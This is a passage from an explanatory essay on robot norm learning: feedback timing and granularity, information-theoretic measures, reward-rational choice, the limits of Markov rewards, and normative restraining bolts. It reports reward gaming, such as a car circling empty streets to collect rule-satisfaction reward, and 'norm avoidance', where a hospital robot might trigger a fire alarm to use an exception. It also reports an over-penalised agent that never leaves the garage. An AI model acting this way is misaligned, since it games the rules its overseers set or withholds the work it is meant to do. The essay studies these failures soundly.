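The timing of feedback matters as well as the number of judgements, because a rating given after an act can't prevent it. On the six-room floor, a robot that learns a separate value for each square breaks the norm at least once at each of the room's two doors before it has learned about both, and up to 25 times if it explores the whole room. A robot that learns one value per room needs only one violation, but it can't avoid that one if it learns only from ratings of its own steps. A person can label the room on the floor plan before the robot moves, so the robot can learn the norm without breaking it.

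These figures are minimums, since a single rating is rarely enough. In the one-step choice from the last section, the robot began with a 50% chance of entering the room, and a rating of −2 lowered this to 38%. If the teacher gives −2 for every entry and doesn't comment on detours, the next three ratings lower the chance to 25%, 13% and then 6%. The robot therefore has to enter the room four times before its chance of entering again falls below 10%.

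The robot could enter less often by reusing its feedback. If it stored the first rating and repeatedly updated its weights on that rating, it would enter less than 10% of the time after one violation, but it could never get down to zero violations. Reusing a negative rating is also risky, because the loss for a negative rating has no lower limit.

The room label doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. In the last section, one update on a label for a room with one door lowered the chance of entering only to 44%. But the robot can repeat that update before it sets off, and about 20 repetitions bring the chance below 10%. These repetitions take computing time but no further work from the teacher, and they cause no violations. If the hospital can't accept even a small chance of entry, the robot can use the label as a filter that removes the action of entering.

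Coarse feedback can still come too late to prevent a violation. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) tests an algorithm that gets one rating for each complete run. Its simulated robot moves around an eight-by-eight grid, collecting coins and heading for a goal, and it can't leave the grid's one danger square once it enters. The rating has four levels in one version and six in another. A run that ends in the danger square gets the lowest rating, each coin raises the rating by one level, and a run that collects every coin and reaches the goal gets the highest. The robot learns an optimal policy from these ratings alone.

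But the robot can learn about the danger square only from ratings of runs that end in it. The algorithm is also "optimistic", meaning that it rates uncertain options favorably so that the robot will try them. This explores a grid efficiently, but it would encourage a hospital robot to look inside the isolation room.

Step-level feedback can prevent a violation if the robot asks before it acts. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (Chi and Malle, 2023), people taught a simulated healthcare robot by either instructing it or evaluating the actions it proposed. If the robot proposes to enter the isolation room and the teacher says no, the robot learns the same thing as it would from a rated violation, without disturbing anyone's isolation. In the one-step choice, the teacher would still give four ratings of −2 to bring the chance below 10%, but no violations would occur.

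The safety advantage of a room label comes from its timing, and proposals have the same advantage. The remaining difference is effort. A robot that knows only about single squares may have to propose entering at both doors and wait for an answer each time, which also takes up the teacher's time.

### Constraints from demonstrations

Scheutz and Little's robot first learns from demonstrations, watching another agent carry out the task without violating norms. It treats the first action it sees in a state as obligatory there. If it later sees a different action in the same state, it treats both as permitted. It treats every action it hasn't seen as forbidden. It then practises the task by ordinary reinforcement learning, choosing only actions that aren't forbidden.

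They tested this in a simulated supermarket with 437 floor positions (19 by 23), where the robot had to reach the shopping baskets. The demonstrations came from another program, which had trained for 2,500 episodes with a reward of 1,000 for reaching the baskets and penalties of 1 for each step and 50 for each norm violation. From 1,000 of this program's runs, the robot derived an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 positions where it would otherwise have had to choose an action.

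With 80% of its decisions already fixed by constraints, the robot completed the task almost every time from the start of practice. A robot that practised without the constraints needed about 1,500 episodes to do well. These are averages over 100 repetitions. The constrained robot broke no norms during or after practice.

Scheutz and Little also tried maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for inferring a reward function from demonstrations. It recovered a reward much like the original but took about 50 hours. They conclude that such methods are infeasible for anything much more complex. The worry is reasonable for this method, but it concerns computing time and doesn't show that reward learning needs more feedback.

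The speed comparison leaves out the training of the demonstrator, a program that went through 2,500 episodes of its own, with a penalty for each norm it broke. The method therefore moved some of the violations to another learner. Human demonstrators who already know the norms would avoid this, but making a thousand trips to the baskets would be a lot of work for them.

The absence of violations follows from the design. If every action has its expected result and every demonstrator complies with the norms, the robot can only do things that a compliant agent has done in the same position. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that this no longer holds when actions have unpredictable results. A robot that ends up in a position where it has seen no demonstrator will treat that position as forbidden, and it has no rule for getting out. The constraints may also be much stricter than the real norms, because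 the robot can't distinguish an obligatory action from one that was merely the quickest.

These constraints apply to single actions in single states, the finest possible level of granularity. The robot learned fast because it had so many of them before it started. Fine-grained constraints can therefore also produce fast learning and compliance, though coarse feedback may take much less effort.

Scheutz and Little's second algorithm derives broader obligations. They applied it to two runs of a full shopping trip, one where the shopper bought chicken and one where it bought lettuce. The algorithm finds the locations that both runs visited and checks what changed between them. At one shared location, both shoppers went from having no basket to having one, so the algorithm infers that a shopper must have a basket at some point. It infers in the same way that the shopper must put something in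 the basket, pay, and get to the exit.

These four obligations don't mention specific positions, so they could apply in a shop with a different layout, whereas the position-by-position constraints fit only one floor plan. But there is little evidence for them. If both shopping lists had included milk, the algorithm could have inferred that everyone must buy milk. Scheutz and Little also didn't test whether the broader obligations speed up learning or prevent violations. Both improvements are needed, because a program that learned a full shopping trip from scratch could commit more than 50 violations in a single early episode.

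### When a region rule slows learning

Broad rules from people have had mixed results. In *Discovery, Evaluation, and Exploration of Human Supplied Options and Constraints*, Rosalia, Tokadlı and colleagues (2015) studied how strong and weak Pac-Man players described their play, and turned the descriptions into rules for a learning program. A "should do" rule became a sequence of moves that the program could choose as a unit, while a "don't do" rule became a list of moves that it could not make in certain states. They trained each program for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 200 trials.

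On the full-sized board, programs with rules from either the strong or the weak players did significantly better than a program with only the basic moves. The strong players' rules worked better than the weak players' and about as well as rules written by machine-learning experts. This is good evidence that abstract advice from people can help a learner, although the combined result doesn't show how much each kind of rule helped.

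The strong players described two prohibitions. The program had to avoid ghosts, and it could not leave a quarter of the board until it had eaten all the food there. Programs that followed only the ghost rule scored significantly higher than programs that followed both, so the region rule lowered scores. The players hadn't always followed their own rules, and Rosalia and colleagues suspect that rules from people commonly have important exceptions.

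The region rule became useful once the program could break it. Programs that followed the ghost rule but sometimes broke the region rule outscored programs that never had the region rule by between 5 and 277 points. The region rule seems to have been good advice about where to stay most of the time but too restrictive as an absolute limit. Rules like this work better as a weight in the reward than as a strict filter.

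Pac-Man's score measures success at the game, and leaving a quarter of the board early wrongs nobody. This matters because the remedy that Rosalia and colleagues propose assumes that there is a safe way to explore the constraints. Their algorithm trains programs with each rule separately and with both together, compares the average scores, and keeps training until it identifies which rule to obey and which to break. A hospital robot that tested the rule about the isolation room in this way would have to break it, unless it could run the test in simulation or ask a member of staff.

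## How much does one piece of feedback tell the robot?

Counting squares or steps shows how much behaviour a piece of feedback covers, but how much the robot learns from it depends on what it didn't already know. Before any teaching, the robot's weights could be almost anything. Each response from the teacher fits some of these possible weights and conflicts with others, so we can measure how much the robot learns by the share of possible weights the response rules out.

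### Cutting the space of weights

Suppose the teacher watches two runs, A and B, and prefers A. Write Φ(A) for the feature totals of run A, which are the discounted counts of each type of square along the way. The total reward of A is then w · Φ(A), where the dot means multiplying each weight by its total and adding up the results. If the teacher prefers the run with the higher reward,

w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) ≥ 0

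The weights that satisfy this condition all lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin, where every weight is zero, so a comparison cuts the space of weights in two.

With two weights, we can draw the cut on paper. Suppose corridors are worth 0 and the robot has to learn the weights of isolation-room squares (the horizontal axis) and the nurses' station (the vertical axis). Doubling both weights leaves the best route unchanged, so only the direction from the origin matters. The robot starts with an even prior, which treats all directions as equally likely.

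The teacher first compares two runs that reach the station at the same moment, one of which crosses the isolation room. She prefers the run that stays out, so the isolation-room weight can't be positive, which rules out the right half of the page. She then compares two runs that keep to the corridors, only one of which reaches the station. She prefers the run that reaches it, which rules out the lower half. The two boundaries are at right angles, so a quarter of the page remains.

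Information theory measures this in bits. Feedback that rules out all but a fraction p of the possibilities carries log₂(1/p) bits, so the first comparison carries 1 bit and the two together carry 2.

A third comparison adds much less information. The teacher prefers the ten-step detour from the first section to the six-step route through the room. This requires an isolation-room weight below −0.13 times the station weight, which is the threshold of −1.3 for a station worth 10. Only 8% of the remaining quarter fails this condition, so the robot could already have predicted her answer with 92% confidence. Her answer gives the robot 0.13 bits. The opposite answer would have given it 3.6 bits, and the average over both, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.41 bits. Repeating one of the first two comparisons would add no information.

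These figures assume a teacher who never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that she picks the wrong run 10% of the time. Her first answer no longer eliminates half the weights, but leaves them with a 10% chance of being right. The robot began with 1 bit of uncertainty about which half was correct, and it still has

0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits

so the answer carried about 0.53 bits. With an error rate of 25%, it would carry only 0.19.

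Repeating a question is now useful if the errors are independent slips. Two answers to the same question, each with a 10% chance of error, together carry about 0.74 bits. But if the teacher has misunderstood which rooms are for isolation, she will probably be wrong both times.

### Richness and coverage in bits

The number of possible answers limits how much one piece of feedback can tell the robot. A choice among n answers carries at most log₂ n bits on average, which is 1 bit for a thumbs up or down and 2.3 bits for a five-point rating. An instruction that picks one of seven actions can carry up to 2.8 bits, and a ten-step plan with four possible moves at each step can carry up to 20. Feedback reaches the limit only if the robot considered all the answers equally likely beforehand. If it already gave one of the seven actions a 70% chance and the others 5% each, the instruction carries about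 1.7 bits on average.

The limit on how many bits a piece of feedback carries doesn't determine how many states it covers. All 2.8 bits of the instruction may concern a single state, and they may not help at the next doorway if the robot's reward function has a separate value for every square. A label on a room is one of two answers, so it carries at most 1 bit on average, but in the six-room example it applied to 25 squares.

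One bit of feedback can tell the robot whether all 25 squares in a room are allowed or forbidden, because the robot assumes that each room on its map is either allowed throughout or forbidden throughout. If each square could separately be allowed or forbidden, with even odds, the robot would have 25 bits to learn. The assumption removes 24 of them, and the teacher provides the last one. A room label is therefore only as reliable as the map's division into rooms.

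### Feedback as a choice

The bits in a piece of feedback depend on what else the teacher could have said or done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, build a general model around this point. They treat every type of feedback as a choice from a set of options C, which may be explicit, like two runs on a screen, or implicit, like all the runs a person could have demonstrated. A *grounding* ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, so that it has a reward. The probability that the person chooses option c, already used for the mark on the isolation room, is then

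P(c | w) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all the options c′ in C and r is the total reward under the weights w. If an option corresponds to several possible runs, r is their average reward. Jeon and colleagues call feedback that fits this model a *reward-rational choice*.

As before, β is the person's reliability. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at infinite β she always picks the best option, so every choice gives constraints on the reward. Between these extremes, if two runs differ in reward by d, she picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(βd)), which is 10% when βd is about 2.2. She therefore makes more mistakes when the runs are close in reward, which seems realistic.

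Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by imagining a person who settles for good-enough options, so her choices fall short of the best by some average amount. Of all the probability distributions with that average shortfall, the formula gives the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that otherwise assumes the least about her.

The model can handle feedback that doesn't look like a choice. A person who switches the robot off could have done nothing instead, so the robot compares staying where it is for the rest of the run with carrying on as planned. The robot treats praise as a choice of the run it has just made, and punishment as a choice of the run the person had expected. This agrees with the virtual-dog experiment, in which people rated a dog against their expectations.

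Region-level feedback can be treated the same way. Jeon and colleagues give the example of the instruction "Avoid the rug", which they ground in all the runs that stay off the rug, weighted equally. When β is large, the instruction implies that these runs have a higher average reward than the runs corresponding to anything else the person could have said. Each comparison again cuts through the space of weights, but the cut now depends on averages over many runs. The alternatives matter because a robot that never moves also avoids the rug, but a person who wanted it to stand still would presumably have told it to.

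But the robot has to guess what else the teacher could have done, and a wrong guess leads to wrong conclusions. For example, a robot using the model can interpret silence as a decision not to press the off switch, whereas one using TAMER learns nothing from silence. That interpretation is useful when the teacher is watching, but it is harmful when she has left the room, because her silence is then not a decision.

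A person's choice between types of feedback can also be informative. In a simulated grid with lava, a person could either correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, every correction led through lava, so switching the robot off was better. A robot that took into account that the person could have corrected its path became more confident that lava was bad than one that considered only the off switch. In another layout, correcting the path was better, and the robot learned more about the importance of reaching the goal.

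The same reasoning could apply to granularity, although Jeon and colleagues did not test this. If a teacher could have marked the whole isolation room but corrected only one step, the robot might infer that she objects to the step and not to the room. That inference would be risky. In the lava grid, robots that assumed the simulated person had chosen the feedback type deliberately did badly when the choice was random. Similarly, a busy nurse may correct a step only because she has no time to find the floor plan.

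### Four types of feedback compared

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* uses reward-rational choice to compare four types of feedback. Machine teaching is the study of how to choose examples for a learner. The researchers assumed a perfectly reliable teacher, so each piece of feedback became one or more constraints on the weights. They measured ambiguity as the share of possible weights that satisfied every constraint.

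The first experiment used a small grid of white and grey squares, with one weight for each colour. The researchers drew between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback of a single type, repeating this 100 times for each number. They also calculated how much ambiguity would remain after unlimited feedback. The table ranks the types from 1 (least ambiguity remaining) to 4 (most).

| Feedback | What it compares | Rank with 5 pieces | Rank with unlimited feedback |
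|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | the best run with others from the same start | 1 | 3 |
| Comparison | any two runs | 2 | 1 |
| Correction | an improved run with the robot's own, from the same start | 3 | 2 |
| Emergency stop | stopping with carrying on | 4 | 4 |

A single demonstration left only a narrow wedge of possible weights. A demonstration contains a choice at every step, so ten steps in a grid with four directions imply that ten actions were each at least as good as three alternatives, which gives 30 constraints, although many overlap. The other types of feedback supply one constraint per piece. Comparisons came close to demonstrations only after 15 or more pieces, while corrections and emergency stops levelled off with much more ambiguity left.

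This ranking counts a demonstration and a comparison as one piece each, although a demonstration usually takes more work. It also depends on the teacher being perfect, because treating a wrong answer as a hard constraint can permanently rule out the true weights.

With unlimited feedback, comparisons have the advantage because they can rank any two runs. Demonstrations show that the best run ranks above the others, but not which of two bad runs is worse. Corrections can rank two bad runs, but only if both have the same starting point. An emergency stop gives information only about features the robot encounters on that run. The study proves that unlimited comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity than any of the other three types, provided that at least one comparison adds something the other type hasn't already implied.

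The ranking of bad runs matters when the best run is unavailable. If a trolley blocks the detour, the robot may have to choose between cutting through the isolation room and leaving the medication undelivered, and demonstrations of the detour don't show which is worse.

Even unlimited feedback from one building can leave the weights ambiguous. Suppose every run the robot could make on a ward includes the same discounted number of lift-lobby squares. The lift-lobby total then cancels out of every difference Φ(A) − Φ(B), so no judgement on runs there can reveal the lift-lobby weight. The study proves a general version of this result and maps the weights that remain possible for 200 grids of two by three squares. Some layouts narrow them to a thin wedge, while others leave a wide range.

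The researchers therefore designed a method that first selects a few layouts that together reveal all the available constraints, then selects feedback within them. They tested it on 50 six-by-six grids and 50 layouts of a game called LavaMiniGrid, holding back a fifth of the layouts to see how well the learned reward transferred. They measured *regret*, which is how much reward the robot loses by following the learned reward function instead of the true one. In the six-by-six grids, every type of selected feedback led to zero regret on the unseen layouts, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to substantially more regret. In the lava game, the selected demonstrations came from 5.5 layouts on average, and the selected emergency stops from 12.

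Surprisingly, emergency stops led to lower regret than comparisons did when feedback in the lava game was random. A square of lava had a weight of −8, far larger in size than any other feature's. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered lava, whereas the two random runs in a comparison rarely differed in how much lava they touched. Feedback that gives little information about the weights in general can therefore still be the most useful type if it reliably concerns the weight that matters. This is encouraging for norm learning, since people are likely to step in when a robot is about to do something unacceptable.

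### Specific and general advice

A person can also comment on a feature directly, without comparing runs. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot that should charge in the living room. "Great job" applies to every feature of what the robot has just done, and "You should have gone to the living room" applies to the features of another action. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" applies to one feature, being in the kitchen with that person. The paper's model treats the sentiment of a remark as a noisy measurement of f · w, where f lists the features the remark is about and w lists the weights. The robot therefore gets a measurement of a single weight from a remark about one feature, but only of a sum of several weights from a remark about a whole run.

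Whether the more general remark is better depends on what the robot will do next. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues studied this in *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022), using a scenario in which a guide helps a tourist pick mushrooms. The nine kinds of mushroom combine three colours with three textures. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted adds 1, solid 0 and striped −1. The tourist doesn't know these values. The guide can give an *instruction*, which names a mushroom to take, or a *description*, which gives the value of one feature. The tourist then picks one mushroom from the patch in front of them and one from each later patch, which the guide won't see.

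The number of patches, H, is called the horizon. The guide wants to maximise the tourist's average reward,

(1/H) × present + (1 − 1/H) × future

where "present" is the expected reward from the current patch and "future" is the average expected reward from a random later patch of three mushrooms.

For example, suppose the current patch contains a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). The formulas in the paper give these expected rewards:

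| What the guide says | This patch | Each later patch | Total, 2 patches | Total, 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| "Spotted is worth 1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 1.34 | 2.46 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 2.87 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | 0.61 | 3.16 |

The instruction works best if this is the only patch. It works poorly in later patches because only a third of them contain a spotted red mushroom, and the tourist picks at random when there isn't one. If there are two patches, the best advice is a description that also helps with the current choice. If there are four, the best advice is a description of green mushrooms, even though the current patch has none.

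General advice overtakes specific advice when

H > 1 + (what it loses now) / (what it gains in each later situation)

Describing green scores 1.67 lower than the instruction in the current patch and 1.03 higher in each later one. The two break even at about 2.6 patches, counting the current one, so describing green is better when there are three or more.

Sumers and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a guide for all 84 possible patches and horizons of up to ten. They also asked 99 people to act as guides, each advising 28 tourists visiting one, two or four patches. The participants mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting two or four. They chose their advice from menus and always had access to the true values, so the experiment shows more about whether people adapt to the horizon than about how they would speak unprompted.

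The researchers then tested how much a learner could infer from the 2,772 pieces of advice. A learner that took the advice literally earned an average of 0.79 per later patch. A second learner, which inferred both the feature values and the guide's horizon, earned 0.94. It could interpret an instruction as meant mainly for the current patch, and a description as meant for later patches too. A third learner, which assumed every guide was thinking only of the current patch, earned 0.83, so how a learner treated the horizon affected how well it generalised.

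In the hospital, the horizon is the number of different situations the robot will face before it hears from the teacher again. If it makes the same delivery every day with a nurse nearby, correcting it at the door may be enough. If it will work alone at night on several wards, telling it that isolation rooms are off limits is better. The teacher can say this even on a ward with no isolation rooms, where judging the robot's runs could not reveal how much weight to give them.

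Marking a room as off-limits may be as useful for the robot's current choice as a specific instruction, since it also settles whether to go through the door in front of the robot. The mark is then more useful overall if it helps in even one later situation. But sometimes the robot needs to know what to do as well as what to avoid. At a junction with seven equally likely moves, one of which leads into the isolation room, the mark eliminates one move and gives 0.22 bits of information about the right choice, while "straight on" gives 2.8. The appendix to *How to talk so AI will learn* reports a similar effect with mushrooms. Instructions become more useful as the number of mushrooms in a patch grows, because one feature is less likely to single out the best mushroom.

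Sumers and colleagues studied single choices that involved no route planning, and their descriptions gave exact values, which a nurse could seldom supply. If she says only that isolation rooms are bad, the robot learns the sign of the weight but not its size, and that may not be enough to change its route.

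## Can a reward function say that a range of behaviour is acceptable?

A teacher who marks five of the six rooms on the floor plan as acceptable hasn't said which of the five she likes best. Most norms similarly forbid or require something and leave the rest open. A reward function gives every route a number, so it also ranks the acceptable routes.

This ranking can arise by accident. For example, the bad rating at the door of the isolation room also raised the weight of corridors. A robot using those weights would prefer a long acceptable route to a short one, although the teacher had expressed no preference between them.

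### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Logicians usually start from obligation. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) uses O(α | β) to mean "α is obligatory when β". A prohibition is then an obligation not to do something. The permissions the paper considers are exceptions to such rules. For example, "The robot may enter the isolation room when it carries emergency medication" lifts a prohibition on entering the room in that case, but doesn't require the robot to go in. In everyday speech, people also call an action permitted when no norm forbids it.

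Some obligations, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only after a violation. For example, a robot that has wrongly entered the isolation room might have to leave by the nearest door and alert the staff.

Malle and colleagues give a permission a strength of 0 on their scale. If a designer used that scale directly as a reward, a permitted action would add nothing to the reward, and whether the robot took it would depend only on the task. That seems right, but a robot that learns from feedback will rarely learn a weight of exactly 0.

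### A penalty is not a prohibition

Suppose a robot loses 10 points of reward for the time and energy it spends on a permitted detour, and 4 points plus a penalty for taking a forbidden shortcut. It takes the detour only if the penalty exceeds 6. In another building, where the detour loses it 30 points and the shortcut still loses it 4 plus the penalty, the penalty has to exceed 26. A robot that learned a penalty of 10 in the first building will obey the norm there and break it in the second.

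More teaching in the first building would hardly help, because every penalty above 6 makes the detour the better route there. Under the softmax policy, a robot with a penalty of 10 already enters the room only 1.8% of the time, so another "detour" from the teacher would barely change the penalty. In the second building, the same robot would enter the room almost every time. Marking the whole room on the floor plan has the same weakness if the robot turns the mark into a penalty.

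An enormous penalty, the obvious remedy, can stop the robot from working at all. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that must avoid collisions above all else and never leaves the garage, because every trip carries some risk. In the hospital, suppose a delivery adds 50 to the robot's reward, the detour subtracts 30, and on one trip in a thousand somebody bumps the robot into the isolation room. Going out is then worth, on average, 20 minus a thousandth of the penalty, so the robot stays at its dock if the penalty is above 20,000. If the risk is one in a hundred, any penalty above 2,000 keeps it there.

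A ward that tolerates occasional violations may find that no penalty fits. Suppose it accepts at most one violation in ten deliveries and, within that limit, wants them as fast as possible. It can choose from three routines:

| Routine | Violations per delivery | Minutes per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 30 |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 20 |
| Hasty | 0.2 | 5 |

The ward prefers moderate to careful, because both are within the limit and moderate is faster. It prefers careful to hasty, because hasty exceeds the limit. If each minute reduces the reward by 1, the first preference requires a penalty below 100 per violation, and the second requires one above 125.

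Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove more generally that a single reward function can reproduce a rule for combining several objectives only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, this excludes rules such as "maximise one thing as long as another reaches a threshold" and rules that give one objective strict priority over another. They also show that a reward function typically can't express rules about what the robot could do, such as "always be able to return to the start".

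These results depend on a strict requirement, that the reward function put all policies in the right order. A suitable reward always exists if it only has to make one chosen policy the best and that policy always takes the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate require the full ordering because learning algorithms seldom find the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of the others matters too. This is a good reason, although a hospital could probably accept mistakes in the order of routines that its robot would never learn.

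### Sets of acceptable policies

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies a kind of task that is closer to a norm, in which the teacher divides the possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The reward function is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. It can express this division in two ways. In the strict version, all acceptable policies have the same value from the starting state, and every other policy has a lower one. In the looser version, acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

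The strict version takes "without ranking" literally, and it is fragile. Suppose two corridors lead to the nurses' station, and both are acceptable. The reward has one weight for each corridor and one for the station, γ is 0.9, and pacing up and down for ever is unacceptable. In building A, both corridors are two squares long, so they tie only if their weights are equal. In building B, the left one is three squares long. With the station worth 10, equal weights produce a tie there only if each corridor square is worth 1:

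- right: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 10
- left: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 × 10 = 10
- pacing for ever: 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10

The robot would then have no reason to deliver anything. Weights of 0 for both corridors work in building A, and weights of 0 for the right and about 0.3 for the left work in building B, but no set of weights works in both. A reward that could also penalise turning round would solve this particular problem. But Abel and colleagues prove that for some tasks, no single reward on states and actions works in every environment, even though a suitable one exists for each environment separately.

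The looser version suits norms better. If the station is worth 10 and corridors are worth 0, the two routes in building B are worth 8.1 and 7.3, and pacing is worth 0. The robot will always choose the shorter corridor, but that is acceptable on the ward.

### Passing two people in a corridor

Even the looser version is impossible for some norms. Suppose a robot meets two people one after the other and must pass both on the same side, either left or right. The side it chooses for the first person doesn't affect whom it meets next. Let a_L and a_R be the rewards for passing the first person on the left and right, and b_L and b_R the rewards for passing the second.

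Left-left has to beat left-right, so

a_L + γb_L > a_L + γb_R

and therefore b_L > b_R. Right-right has to beat right-left, so

a_R + γb_R > a_R + γb_L

and therefore b_R > b_L. The two requirements contradict each other, whatever the rewards and the discount factor. Abel and colleagues prove their impossibility result with an example of the same structure, in which the agent must choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it never changes direction.

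Finer feedback doesn't help here. A teacher who rates single steps will rate a left pass at the second meeting as good if the first pass was on the left and bad if it was on the right. If these two cases are equally common, her ratings cancel out. Ratings of whole runs also cancel out when the robot tries to explain them with one reward for each side at each meeting.

The contradiction disappears if the robot's state includes the side on which it passed the first person. The second meeting is then two states, "after left" and "after right", which can have different rewards. If the reward is 1 for passing on the same side again and 0 for everything else, both acceptable policies have a value of γ and both unacceptable ones have a value of 0.

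However, the robot needs to know what to remember. Remembering the previous side only doubles the number of states, but if the robot kept its whole history because it didn't know which part mattered, the tenth meeting alone would have 512 versions. A teacher can supply the missing feature by saying "keep to the side you started on", but not by saying "good" or "bad".

It is hard to say how often real norms run into this problem. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. But real norms aren't random sets, and a reward function can express some of them, such as a ban on entering one room. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also weakens some counterexamples.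 Its framework doesn't allow a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the robot never reaches, because they have the same outcomes. This objection doesn't apply to the passing norm, because people can see the robot switch sides.

Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. It compares each acceptable policy with the unacceptable policies that differ from it in exactly one state. The algorithm is efficient relative to the number of policies on the teacher's list, but nobody could write out that list for an ordinary norm, because a floor of 150 squares with four moves from each has 4¹⁵⁰ policies.

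### Filters and rules in logic

A filter like the one in Scheutz and Little's supermarket robot works however long the detour is, and it doesn't rank the actions it allows. It works less well when norms conflict or the robot has already broken one. If emergency medication must arrive within two minutes and the only fast route runs through the isolation room, a filter that enforces both norms may leave the robot no permitted actions. A filter that only blocks entry gives no guidance to a robot that is already inside.

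Another option is to write the norm down in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "eventually" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". With ◇ for "now or at some later point", the robot violates the passing norm if

◇(left ∧ ◇right) ∨ ◇(right ∧ ◇left)

that is, if it passes someone on one side and later passes someone on the other. The formula mentions no particular corridor and covers any number of meetings. A program can convert it into an automaton, a small machine that here needs to distinguish only "no pass yet", "left so far", "right so far" and "switched". The formula therefore tells the robot what to remember.

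A robot could also infer such formulas from people's behaviour. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) compares this approach with inverse reinforcement learning. Some of the demonstrators followed explicit norms in temporal logic, and others maximised a reward. Including both kinds was sensible, because each method has an advantage with demonstrators who behave as it assumes.

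Logic also has drawbacks. Something has to label each moment as a left pass, a right pass or neither, and a wrong label can produce a false violation or hide a real one. A temporal logic formula also describes only what happens, while an obligation concerns what ought to happen, so Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan use formulas to describe violations and attach a punishment to each violation.

### Normative restraining bolts

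Their method adapts the restraining bolt, which originally gave a learner extra reward whenever it satisfied a formula. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) explains why this goes wrong with a rule like "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop". In logic, the rule is satisfied whenever there are no pedestrians, so a car can collect reward by driving around empty streets and never reaching its destination.

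In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan therefore punish violations instead, as Malle and colleagues recommend. In a normative restraining bolt, each norm has an automaton that tracks the robot's behaviour. When the automaton detects a violation, the robot loses a set number of points and the automaton resets to detect the next one. The robot's state includes the states of all the automata, which gives the robot the memory that the passing norm requires. But the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of norms.

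The sizes of the punishments still matter, as in the detour example. The 2025 version of the method computes them for a given environment and ranking of the norms. If the norms never conflict, the optimal policy under these punishments commits as few violations as possible, counting later ones less. If they conflict, the higher-ranked norm takes priority. Computing the punishments for two norms in a fairly small environment took up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

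For larger environments, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler search for good punishments by trial and error and train neural networks with them. They tested this in Pac-Man, where eating a scared ghost earns 200 points. One set of norms forbade eating ghosts but made an exception for blue ones, so only orange ghosts were off limits. The table shows the average number of ghosts eaten per game by two standard learning algorithms: DQN, which estimates Q-values, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly.

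| Algorithm | Orange (forbidden) | Blue (permitted) |
|---|---|---|
| DQN without norms | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| DQN with norms | 0.05 | 1.90 |
| PPO without norms | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| PPO with norms | 0.02 | 0.73 |

Both algorithms learned the prohibition, but only DQN made full use of the permission. PPO ate 60% fewer blue ghosts than before, although nothing punished it for eating them. The researchers think PPO had trouble telling the two colours apart. If so, the formula expressed the permission correctly, but PPO's features didn't distinguish the colours well enough for it to apply the permission.

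In a harder test, the program had to eat a ghost before its score reached 100, although a lower-priority norm forbade eating ghosts. PPO missed the deadline in about 4% of games and ate 1.03 ghosts per game, so it mostly broke the weaker norm only the one time it had to. DQN won only 18% of its games and missed the deadline in 41%. When the researchers added a contrary-to-duty obligation to pause for a turn after eating a ghost, both algorithms almost always obeyed it.

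These results took a lot of computing. The search ran 100 trials for each set of norms and trained five policies per trial. The longest training runs took about five hours each, so a search made up of them would take about 2,500 hours on a single processor core. Training from images failed for the sets with conflicting norms.

Explicit exceptions create another problem, which *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) calls norm avoidance. An agent may deliberately create the conditions for an exception to reach its goal without violating the norm. If the hospital robot is allowed to cross the isolation room during a fire alarm, it could learn to set off the alarm.

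### Separate objectives

Researchers who favour reward learning can reply that none of this rules out rewards. The passing norm needed one more fact in the state, and restraining bolts themselves work by changing the reward. These researchers can also give the robot several separate reward functions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses one function to reward the task and another to penalise each violation. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that several rewards together can characterise every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

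With the passing norm, for example, one score gives a point for passing right at the first meeting and a point for passing left at the second. The other gives a point for passing left at the first and a point for passing right at the second.

| Sides | First score | Second score |
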